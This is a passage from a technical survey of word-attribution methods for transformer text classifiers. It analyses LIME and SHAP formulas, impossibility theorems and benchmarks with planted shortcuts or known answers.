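"Dreadful" and "the" have the same attention weight, although "dreadful" strongly lowers the output and "the" contributes nothing. Their contributions differ because their readouts differ, and the readout depends on both the value vector and the last layer. LIME's scores also reflect cancellation between heads. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.20 but read it out as 3 and −3, its average contribution is 0 even though its average attention is 0.20.

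The placeholder affects every row. "Fine" and the placeholder each raise the output by 0.05, so LIME gives "fine" a score of 0. "The" gets a slightly negative score only because the placeholder that replaces it is slightly positive. Lopardo and colleagues think it reasonable that a word no different from its replacement gets a score of 0, but they say the replacement token's embedding needs to be chosen carefully. Users will misread a score if they take it as the effect of the word alone rather than its effect compared with the placeholder.

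In one example, Lopardo and colleagues ran seven methods on the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All seven gave "questionable" a prominent score. Only LIME and gradient × input marked any word as negative. Only attention ranked "popular" highest, and it did so whether they averaged over the heads or took the maximum.

### Why long texts help

Whether tokens are replaced or deleted, only the softmax's denominator keeps the output from being additive, so the output is approximately additive if the denominator barely changes. With replacement, the denominator is a sum of T_max exponentiated attention scores. The proof assumes that these terms stay between fixed positive bounds, so no single token can dominate the sum and replacing one changes it little.

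The proof also assumes that the text fills a shrinking share of the T_max positions as T_max grows. LIME never alters the padding, so the padding helps keep the softmax denominator stable. If each word adds 1 to the denominator and each placeholder or padding token adds 0.5, replacing every word in a 20-word text padded to 256 positions lowers the denominator from 138 to 128, or by 7 per cent. For a 200-word text, it falls from 228 to 128, or by 44 per cent. Many practical transformers exclude padding from the softmax, so padding doesn't stabilize their denominators even for short texts.

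Repeated words cause a different problem. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so removing a frequent word changes many terms of the denominator at once. In the extreme case, where two words each make up half the text, removing either one can change the denominator drastically. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that their formula still holds if no word takes up much of the text. LIME's software has an option to treat each occurrence as a separate part.

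### Two problems with the formula

The factor of 3/2 conflicts with the earlier results on LIME. The theorem's assumptions allow the placeholder to receive exactly as much attention as each word it replaces. In that case, the classifier is exactly additive on the masked copies, with a score of α(c − c_h) for each word. LIME must return these scores unchanged, so the factor has to be 1.

The discrepancy comes from an averaging step in the proof. The factor is 3 times the average share of words removed in copies that keep a given word. Lopardo and colleagues weight every number of removals equally, which makes this share 1/2 and the factor 3/2. But a copy with few removals is more likely to keep the word. Accounting for this makes the share 1/3 and the factor 1. The correction scales all scores equally, so their signs and order don't change, but "dreadful" now scores −0.65 instead of −0.98.

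The formula also lacks the comparison with A that appears in the gradient. If "dreadful" gives way to a placeholder that draws less attention, the rest of the text gets a larger share. How much this matters depends on the output of the text as a whole. In a long text that fills a small part of the available positions, LIME's score for a word is closer to

α (c − A) − α_h (c_h − A)

For "dreadful" this gives −0.95 if the output is 2, and −0.35 if the output is −2. Apart from the factor, this differs from the published formula by (α − α_h)A. The difference is negligible if the output is near 0 or the placeholder gets as much attention as the word. Otherwise it varies from word to word and can change how the words rank. For example, if every token has a readout of 2, the classifier outputs 2 whatever LIME removes, so all scores must be 0. The theorem would still give a score of 0.45 to a word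 with a weight of 0.20.

The theorem's stated error does not cover this gap. In the conference version, the error term grows with T_max. This must be a misprint, because the proof arrives at errors proportional to T_max^(−3/2) and T_max^(ε−2) for a text of T_max^ε words, with ε below 1. Both shrink faster than the scores, which are of order 1/T_max. However, the proof establishes its bound for one position's contribution, then sums over all T_max positions without enlarging the bound. The missing term is of order 1/T_max, like the scores, so it does not shrink relative to them as texts get longer. Lopardo and colleagues presented the result again in January 2025, keeping the factor of 3/2 and giving the formula as an approximation with no error term.

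LIME's scores still depend on the sign and size of the readout and on the placeholder, but predicting their numerical values requires the corrected expression.

### The check on film reviews

Lopardo and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 IMDb film reviews and compared their formula with the official LIME software's output on 25,000 test reviews. They did not exclude reviews with repeated words. The average error was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219.

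This error is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual word scores for a review, measured in units of the classifier's output rather than as a percentage. An error of 0.808 would be about 0.10 per word if it were spread evenly over 71 distinct words, the number in one plotted review. If it were concentrated in one word, it would be comparable to the largest scores, since the ten words in a plot from the 2025 presentation have scores between about −1.5 and 1.0.

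Lopardo and colleagues call the match very good, but they do not report the typical norm of the vector of LIME scores, which a reader would need to judge the error. If that norm were about 1.6, a formula that made every score 50% too large would produce an error of 0.8 with no other mistake. The average error is therefore compatible with either a good approximation or a wrong scaling factor. An error relative to the size of the scores would have been more informative.

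The theorem assumes that LIME replaces words with a placeholder, but the software deletes them by default. This difference matters less here than it would for most transformers, because the classifier pads the text back to 256 positions. Deleting a word in effect adds a placeholder at the end and shifts each later word one position earlier.

### Deeper models

The formulas depend on each word having its own readout, which is generally no longer the case if a feed-forward network or another attention layer follows. Lopardo and colleagues expect approximation errors to accumulate across layers. They consider it easy to include skip connections, which are linear and add a layer's input back to its output.

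In their appendix, they tested a classifier with six layers of six heads each, which reached 82.22 per cent accuracy on the film reviews. For one review classified as negative, they compared LIME's scores with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and found a correlation of −0.424. They attribute the minus sign to the negative classification, since attention weights cannot be negative. The correlation rose to 0.672 when they took absolute values of the LIME scores.

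They read this as a sign that the two remain related in deeper models. With a correlation of 0.672, a straight-line fit on attention would account for about 45 per cent of the variation in the absolute scores, but it would not predict their signs. More importantly, the experiment compares LIME only with attention and uses no readouts, so it does not test whether anything like the closed formula holds for six layers. It also covers only one review, which is very little evidence.

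The 2025 presentation left more layers, skip connections and non-linearities to future work. Some later research traces scores through deep transformers numerically. *LIG* (2026) uses integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. It applies them to the separate modules within each layer, chains the results together, and compares them with scores computed for the layer as a whole. This approach can handle the non-linear parts that the closed formulas leave out, but it requires a new calculation for each input instead of giving a formula in the model's parameters.

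## General theorems on what additive scores can reveal about any model

The formulas for a single attention layer no longer hold once a feed-forward network follows. Several more general theorems treat the model as a black box and rely only on properties of the scores, so they apply to any transformer that meets their assumptions. Most of them, however, concern the worst model in some large class, which may behave very differently from a model trained in practice.

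### The same score for opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in PNAS) concerns feature-scoring methods that are complete and linear. A feature is a single input value, such as an applicant's income. A method is complete if the scores sum to the model's output on the input minus its average output on a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME does not.

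A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only the number of years an applicant has held a job. The applicant has 5 years, and the baseline is a single reference applicant with 8. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at 5 years minus its output at 8. The table gives four possible models, each linear between the listed points.

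| Model | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

Models A, B and C all give the applicant's job tenure a score of 1, yet one more year in the job raises A's output by 1, lowers B's by 1 and leaves C's unchanged. Model D matches A between 4 and 6 years but gets a score of −2. These mismatches between score and behavior come from the output at 8 years, which has no bearing on what happens near 5. The example extends to models with more features because, by linearity, adding functions of other features leaves the tenure score unchanged.

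The general theorem applies to any rule that uses only the scores to guess which of two behaviours a model shows near the input, such as rising or falling. In the worst case over the class of models, the rule's probabilities of recognising each behaviour when it is present sum to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. Two models with opposite behaviours can therefore have the same scores, and the rule gives the same answer for both. The construction requires that some of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class include piecewise linear functions there. Bilodeau and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second requirement.

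Bilodeau and colleagues draw two practical conclusions. The first is about recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better result. A user cannot reliably tell from the scores alone whether to increase or decrease a feature. The second is about spurious features, which a model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The scores do not prove that the model ignores the watermark when its score is 0, or that small changes to the watermark matter when its score is large. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

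### What carries over to masked text

The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, but a word in a masked text is either present or absent. In a text of one word, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of removing that word. With two words, a word's score can differ from the effect of removing it, because a Shapley value also depends on masks that the user may not care about.

| Words present | Output of model P | Output of model Q |
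|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| first only | 1 | 3 |
| second only | 0 | 2 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

In both models, the first word has a Shapley value of 1 and the second has a value of 0. Deleting the first word from the full text lowers P's output by 1 but raises Q's by 1. A large enough transformer could produce either set of outputs, so a word's Shapley value does not determine even whether deleting only that word raises or lowers the output.

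The reversal in model Q requires a very strong interaction. Its words have separate effects of 3 and 2 but a combined effect of only 1, so the interaction is −4. In a two-word text, a word's Shapley value differs from the effect of deleting it by exactly half the interaction. If a model's interactions are weak, few such reversals are possible. Determining whether they are weak in trained transformers requires measuring how well additive models fit on typical inputs.

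Integrated gradients on token embeddings is closer to the theorem's setting because embeddings are continuous. But softmax attention is not piecewise linear, so a transformer can only approximate the functions in the proof.

### Beyond the worst case

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for failures that do not depend on a specially constructed model. In one calculation, the model is f(x) = axⁿ − x, the input is x = 1, and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. However, the proof in the 2022 preprint leaves out the mean of the baseline, so it works only if that mean is 0. How often the signs disagree depends heavily on the baseline. When n = 2, they disagree about 31 per cent of the time with a baseline split evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, but only about 1 per cent of the time with a baseline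 of 0.9 alone, which also meets the stated conditions.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. On some tabular tasks, plain gradients did much better, and so did a version of LIME that adds small amounts of noise to the input instead of masking parts of it. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

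None of these networks was a transformer, and the image tests changed one pixel at a time, which seldom changes a classifier's output much. Changing a number slightly also differs from removing a word. But when SHAP removes words the same way the user does, the deletion the user asks about is one of the comparisons that go into the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the user's specific question by testing the model directly. To learn whether a feature matters within some range, they run the model on random values from that range and check whether the output changes. This test produces no false positives. If the model's slope has a known limit, the chance of missing a real dependence falls exponentially with the number of runs. For ten features that each change by 5 per cent, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which the output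 changes by over 1 per cent.

Running the model directly on masked text often takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values. One extra run gives the exact effect of deleting a word, and 190 runs cover every pair of words in a 20-word text. A Shapley value averages over many masks, so it is a poor substitute when only one mask is in question.

What a score reveals also depends on what the user already knows about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models consistent with a prediction to a less complex set, where complexity is the ability to fit random labels. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP scores are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but are informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients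 are also not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, even though a gradient reliably gives the effect of a small enough change. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust their models are, or report explanations for a region around the input. For a transformer, developers might similarly disclose how strongly the words in a typical text interact when some are masked.

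### Different methods fit different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model must match the black box's outputs or its slopes. The table describes six of the methods.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
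|---|---|---|
| LIME | masks, with more weight on nearly complete inputs | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | masks, with more weight on nearly complete and nearly empty inputs | outputs |
| Occlusion | masks that single out one part at a time | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| Gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | the input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | slopes |

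Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem's bound is the smallest worst-case error that any linear surrogate could achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least that big. For the two-word text "the good" from the introductory example, every additive surrogate is off by at least 0.25 on one or more of the four outputs, and the single-deletion scores are off by 1 on the empty text.

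This result is weak for any particular use. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood that contains it, which users may not care about. The guaranteed error is also close to zero if the model is nearly additive. But as in the two-word example, the best explanation depends on the altered inputs.

Han and colleagues found the same dependence when they tested a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. They altered the features that each method scored as unimportant and measured how much the output changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added. In text, the natural counterpart of setting a feature to zero is masking a word, which favours LIME and Kernel SHAP. None of the eight methods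 covers replacing one word with another, such as "wonderful" with "terrible", and Han and colleagues recommend designing new methods for such discrete changes.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, object to describing Shapley values as local approximations because the values do not depend on how the model behaves very close to the input. The dispute is mostly about the word "local". Kernel SHAP does fit a linear model to masked inputs, as Han and colleagues say, but many of those inputs have nearly all their features masked.

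### What a Shapley value adds together

Bordt and von Luxburg describe exactly what goes into a Shapley value. Once someone has chosen a removal rule, the output splits into a constant, a separate effect fᵢ for each part, an interaction fᵢⱼ for each pair, and so on up to an interaction among all the parts. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σⱼₖ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Shapley values split each interaction equally among the features involved. If the model has no interactions, only fᵢ remains, and the Shapley values recover the model's separate effects exactly, even when they are nonlinear. The version of SHAP that most software uses ignores the dependence between features, so this recovery works however strongly the features depend on one another. The version that conditions on the remaining features recovers the effects exactly only if the features are statistically independent.

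When the averaging classifier scores the earlier text with one "good" and two occurrences of "the", "good" has a separate effect of 2 and an interaction of −1 with each "the". All three words together have an interaction of 2/3. The Shapley value of "good" is therefore 2 − ½ − ½ + 2/9, or about 1.22, and each "the" gets about −0.28. A reader who sees only these Shapley values cannot tell whether they come from separate effects or from interactions. A part can even score 0 because large interactions cancel.

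To separate the two, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a score to every group of up to n parts. They prove that these scores recover any model whose interactions involve at most n parts, under the same conditions as before. In the three-word text, ordinary Shapley values differ from the model's output by up to 0.78 on some masks. Adding scores for pairs reduces the largest error to 0.11, and adding a score for all three words together reduces it to zero.

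The longer explanation quickly becomes hard to read, because a text of 20 words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Averaging also creates interactions of every order. In this classifier, "good" has an interaction of size 2/(m + 1) with every group of m occurrences of "the", so explaining a text with "good" and ten occurrences of "the" exactly requires terms that involve up to eleven words.

In practice, an accurate model may not need many interactions. On four tabular datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that additive models performed fairly well compared with more complicated classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case according to similar cases, had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. Bordt and von Luxburg did not measure interactions in a transformer.

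### Relevance in the logical sense

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with logical guarantees. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. They report that exact Shapley values can be 0 for relevant features and can rank irrelevant ones at the top.

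A model with two features, each either 0 or 1, is enough to produce this result.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

For the input in the top row, the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. But if SHAP replaces missing features with 0 and 1 equally often, it gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.5. These scores depend on the bottom two rows, where the first feature has a different value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the misleading scores to this kind of averaging over inputs that have little to do with the prediction.

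The usual reply is that the fault lies in the value function, the rule that assigns a worth to each set of features, rather than in the Shapley formula. Suppose a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0, as logic requires. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new value functions and argues that the corrected scores avoid the known failures. The original scores are still correct as averages, since the second feature matters a great deal whenever the first is 0. They mislead only readers who take them to show which features guarantee the prediction.

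The counterexamples show what can happen but give little idea of how often it happens in trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva worked with functions small enough to write out as complete tables, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concedes that searching through all such functions is feasible only when there are few features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection that counterexamples should come from complex classifiers used in practice.

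SHAP for text usually deletes words or replaces them with a placeholder, so it doesn't average over other words that might have stood there, but a milder form of the problem remains. Suppose deleting "very" from a review doesn't change the model's prediction as long as "wonderful" is present. The Shapley value of "very" still reflects its effect in masked copies of the review that lack "wonderful".

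### Many equally good models

These theorems all concern explanations of a single model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider the effect of retraining the model. They claim that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores sum to the output.

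Their premise is that correlated features allow many models to be almost equally accurate while relying on different features. One credit model might depend mainly on income and another mainly on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking of the features must differ between the two models, a stable one must stay the same, and a complete one cannot contain ties. This contradiction follows almost immediately from the premise, so the result's importance depends on how often the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable.

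These figures need independent confirmation. The title page lists three independent researchers and no journal or conference. The proof assistant Lean has verified that the theorems follow from the axioms, but this doesn't show that the axioms describe real training. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about methods that have both.

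The argument does not limit explanations of a single fixed transformer, because a ranking can only be stable or unstable across several models. It also concerns feature importance over a whole dataset, not the scores of words in one text. It matters more when an investigator wants to learn about the data. For example, someone who fine-tunes a transformer on medical notes and treats its SHAP scores as evidence about a disease could get a different ranking after retraining, even if each set of scores correctly describes its model.

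## Experiments in which the right answer is known

An explanation may give strange scores because it misdescribes the model or because the model really depends on something strange. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In one sentence, gradient length gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient × input give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with good reviews learns nothing from these scores, because nobody knows what the model does with "eastwood".

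Some researchers build datasets in which they decide what determines the label. If a model predicts the labels almost perfectly, they know which words or pixels it must rely on, and they can check whether those receive high attribution scores. This check depends on evidence that the model learned the intended rule, and that evidence is much stronger in some experiments than in others.

### Labels made from a sum of word weights

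Leemann and colleagues ran training experiments alongside their impossibility proof, using a vocabulary of ten words. "Perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6. "Worst", "bad" and "ok" have the corresponding negative weights, and "the", "we", "movie" and "watch" have a weight of 0. Texts have 15 words on average and at most 30. The words are drawn independently, and two-thirds of them are neutral. The sum of a text's weights is the log-odds of a positive label, and the label is drawn at random with the corresponding probability. A text with a sum of 1.5 is labelled positive about 82 per cent of the time.

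They trained BERT, GPT-2, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and several fully connected networks, which have no attention, on such texts. They then tested the models on texts containing only the word "perfect", repeated different numbers of times. According to the rule, the log-odds should be 1.5 times the number of copies. The fully connected networks roughly matched this, but the transformers gave almost the same output however many copies there were, and adding layers did not help. These transformers were unmodified and had position embeddings, so the failure extends beyond the simplified transformers in the proof.

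Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP scores for the repeated words. Each copy of "perfect" should score 1.5 regardless of the text's length, and the scores for a fully connected network were close to 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

### Whose mistake is it?

A short calculation suggests that this is not an error in SHAP. Suppose a model outputs 0 for an empty text and 2.5 for any number of copies of "perfect", much as the four-layer BERT mentioned earlier gave 2.5 for both one copy and two. The Shapley values must sum to 2.5, and the copies are interchangeable, so each of k copies scores 2.5/k. A single copy scores 2.5, each of two scores 1.25, and each of ten scores 0.25. The scores start above 1.5 and fall below it as the text grows, which is the pattern Leemann and colleagues found.

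SHAP therefore divides up the trained model's output correctly. The model never learned that each further "perfect" adds 1.5, so an explanation with that value would have been wrong about the model. Leemann and colleagues conclude that additive explanations cannot recover the process behind the data when the model is a transformer. This is a fair warning for a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but the information was lost in training, before anyone computed an explanation.

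The explanation is also wrong if its scores are read as predictions about single deletions. In the text with ten copies of "perfect", each copy has a score of 0.25, but deleting one doesn't change the model's output. An extra copy adds 1.5 in the data and 0 in the model, so the model's error is the gap between 1.5 and 0, and the explanation's error is the gap between 0 and 0.25. Only comparing the scores with the model's own outputs can separate the two errors.

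The repeated-word texts are also a severe test because they are very unlike the training data. About 96 per cent of the training texts have between 10 and 20 words, and a typical one contains "perfect" once or not at all. Because their lengths vary so little, a model that averages can fit most of these texts fairly well, so training did little to make the transformers learn to add. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that training covered the altered inputs, so under it a text of ten "perfect"s would not be a valid test of faithfulness.

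Additive models did much better on ordinary texts. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model, with one weight per word, to each transformer's outputs on 10,000 new texts of the same kind as the training data. The mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the architecture and the number of layers. The published weights and word frequencies imply that the true log-odds of such texts have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, a sum of word weights reproduces over 90 per cent of the variation. The surrogate that Leemann and colleagues designed around the softmax had lower errors in every case, between 0.07 and 0.28, so the transformers do depart from additivity, but far less on ordinary texts than the results for repeated words suggest.

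### Shortcuts planted in real text

Bastings and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would show developers the shortcuts a text classifier had learned. Shortcuts are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere, and classifiers often learn them. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

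To find out which methods can, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full-length IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied a text, inserted marker words that occur nowhere else in the data, and set the label according to the markers, whatever the text said. These synthetic examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger. They tried three rules:

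- One marker indicates the label by itself.
- The same marker indicates the label only if a companion marker is also present.
- Two markers appear together, and their order indicates the label.

For the two-marker rules, they also inserted single markers into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a marker on its own carried no information about the label.

They then verified that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. A BERT trained only on the original data did no better than chance on the same texts, at 50 per cent, so the markers were the only usable clue to the label. The word-weight experiment did not include such a check. A similar one on the repeated words would have ruled out the transformers before anyone ran SHAP.

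The measure of success is precision, the share of the top-scored words that are markers. It is calculated from the top word for the single-marker rule and the top two words for the other rules. The table gives the range of precision for BERT across the three datasets, with the best settings for LIME and generally the best settings for integrated gradients.

| Method | One marker | Marker with companion | Ordered pair |
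|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

LIME almost never misses a single marker, but with two-marker rules its average precision drops to 0.75. A method that always found one marker and always missed the other would score 0.5. The drop is probably because the rule applies only when both markers are present, and in a long text only about a third of LIME's altered copies keep both. In the other copies, the model has to rely on the ordinary words of the review, and LIME attributes the resulting predictions to those words.

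Attention does not seem to cause LIME's trouble with interactions. Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and LIME's average precision on the two-marker rules was 0.78, about the same as for BERT.

The gradient methods, by contrast, depended heavily on the architecture. The length of the gradient worked best on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the markers in the two-marker rules. Gradient × input, the worst method on BERT, found every marker on the LSTM. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

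The winning method is mainly useful for finding words. The length of a gradient has no sign, so it cannot show which class a marker favours, and it does not predict how far deleting the marker lowers the output. High precision shows only that the important words rank at the top.

LIME's performance also depended on its settings. It found the single marker in 67 per cent of the Wikipedia comments with 100 altered copies and in 98 per cent with 1,000, but using 3,000 added little. Replacing words with BERT's unknown-word token almost always worked better than replacing them with its pre-training mask token. Deleting words, which is LIME's default, was worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token did worse because, unlike the unknown-word token, it never appears in the task-specific training. If so, some of LIME's apparent weakness comes from the model's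 erratic behaviour on unfamiliar input.

The experiment used only one training run per model and did not include SHAP, so it provides no direct evidence on one of the two most popular methods.

### Images and beer reviews with random labels

Planting a feature that correlates with the label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird photographs, in which the background correlated perfectly with the animal. A model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so there was no single right answer, although the benchmark's designers had assumed that a correct explanation must highlight the background.

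Zhou and colleagues remove the ambiguity by reassigning the labels at random before they plant anything. The original content is then unrelated to the labels, so a model can do better than chance only by using the planted feature. They can also preserve part of the original signal by keeping each two-class label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. No model can then expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r without the planted feature.

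The main image test used 100 convolutional networks trained to tell pairs of bird species apart. The images in one class had a watermark, a blur, added noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy, so nearly all of the attribution score should fall on the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69 per cent of its score there. The region covered 40 per cent of the image, so scores scattered at random would have placed 40 per cent in it.

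The shortfall may not be entirely due to SHAP. The measure adds up absolute values, so small random errors across the rest of the image accumulate instead of cancelling. High accuracy also proves only what a network relies on in complete images, not how it reacts when patches are missing. If a removed patch looks like a blur or a change of brightness, the network may respond to it, and a faithful score would include that response. Zhou and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

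Explanations often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network that has learned that watermarked birds belong to one class can assign an image to the other class because its corner is empty. But blanking out an empty corner doesn't add a watermark, so the output hardly changes and the corner receives little attribution. Someone inspecting an image from the class without watermarks could easily miss the reason for the prediction. When Zhou and colleagues let the original image carry some information as well, the share of attribution SHAP gave the watermark declined as expected, but they did not see this trend for the other alterations.

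The text experiments tested attention weights, not surrogates. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer on top was over 97 per cent accurate. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and got 8.6 per cent of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3 per cent over eleven training runs.

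In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the matching articles were in the second half, they got 12.0 per cent of the attention and the useless ones got 12.6 per cent. This may be partly because the LSTM passes information along the sentence before the attention layer, so weight on a neighbouring word can reflect information about an article. The same kind of mixing happens in every transformer with more than one layer. However, the experiments did not include a transformer, and they tested LIME and SHAP only on images.

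### Features inside GPT-2

A more recent test applied SHAP to a transformer's internal features instead of its input words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and applied SHAP to the probes.

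The test with a known answer uses 100 pairs of sentences that differ by one edit. The edit either deletes the only sentiment word in a sentence or appends a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to a neutral sentence. The features whose activation changes must carry the effect of the edit, so good scores should rank them above features that stay the same. The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature outranks a randomly chosen unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

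| Edit | SHAP, per sentence | SHAP, averaged over sentences | Probe weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

SHAP did well on insertions but no better than guessing on deletions. The deletions did affect GPT-2. The difference between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs and 70 per cent of the insertion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features and changes each one too little to notice. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. The result for watermarks was similar.

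The results for insertions and deletions may differ because of where the edited word stands. The features come from the last token of the sentence. An inserted word always stands at the end, next to that token, whereas a deleted word may have stood anywhere. The averaged SHAP scores, which are the same for every sentence, also did exactly as well on insertions as the scores for the individual sentence, so success on this test doesn't require an explanation of the particular sentence.

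In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the same pair of words. Across 116 features, the sizes of the SHAP scores and the effects correlated only weakly, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural probe. The signs of the averaged scores did not predict the direction of the effects. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right about GPT-2. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the weak correlations between scores and effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

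For the linear probe, these low correlations cannot come from an error in SHAP, because the probe is a weighted sum and SHAP's scores for a weighted sum are exact. Each score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and the average. The scores describe the probe but not GPT-2, which may make little use of the features the probe relies on. Presenting an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model risks the same mistake with any attribution method.

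### Substitutes for a known answer in larger models

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B has more than 500 times as many. Several recent evaluations on larger language models use a weaker standard than an answer known by construction.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) takes its reference labels from two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-Thinking, and counts a word as important only if both select it. These labels therefore measure plausibility, as judged by models instead of human annotators. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) covers GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, and treats explanations as faithful to the extent that their quality scores correlate with the models' published benchmark accuracies. But a model's accuracy doesn't determine whether an explanation of it is good, so the correlation is weak evidence of faithfulness.

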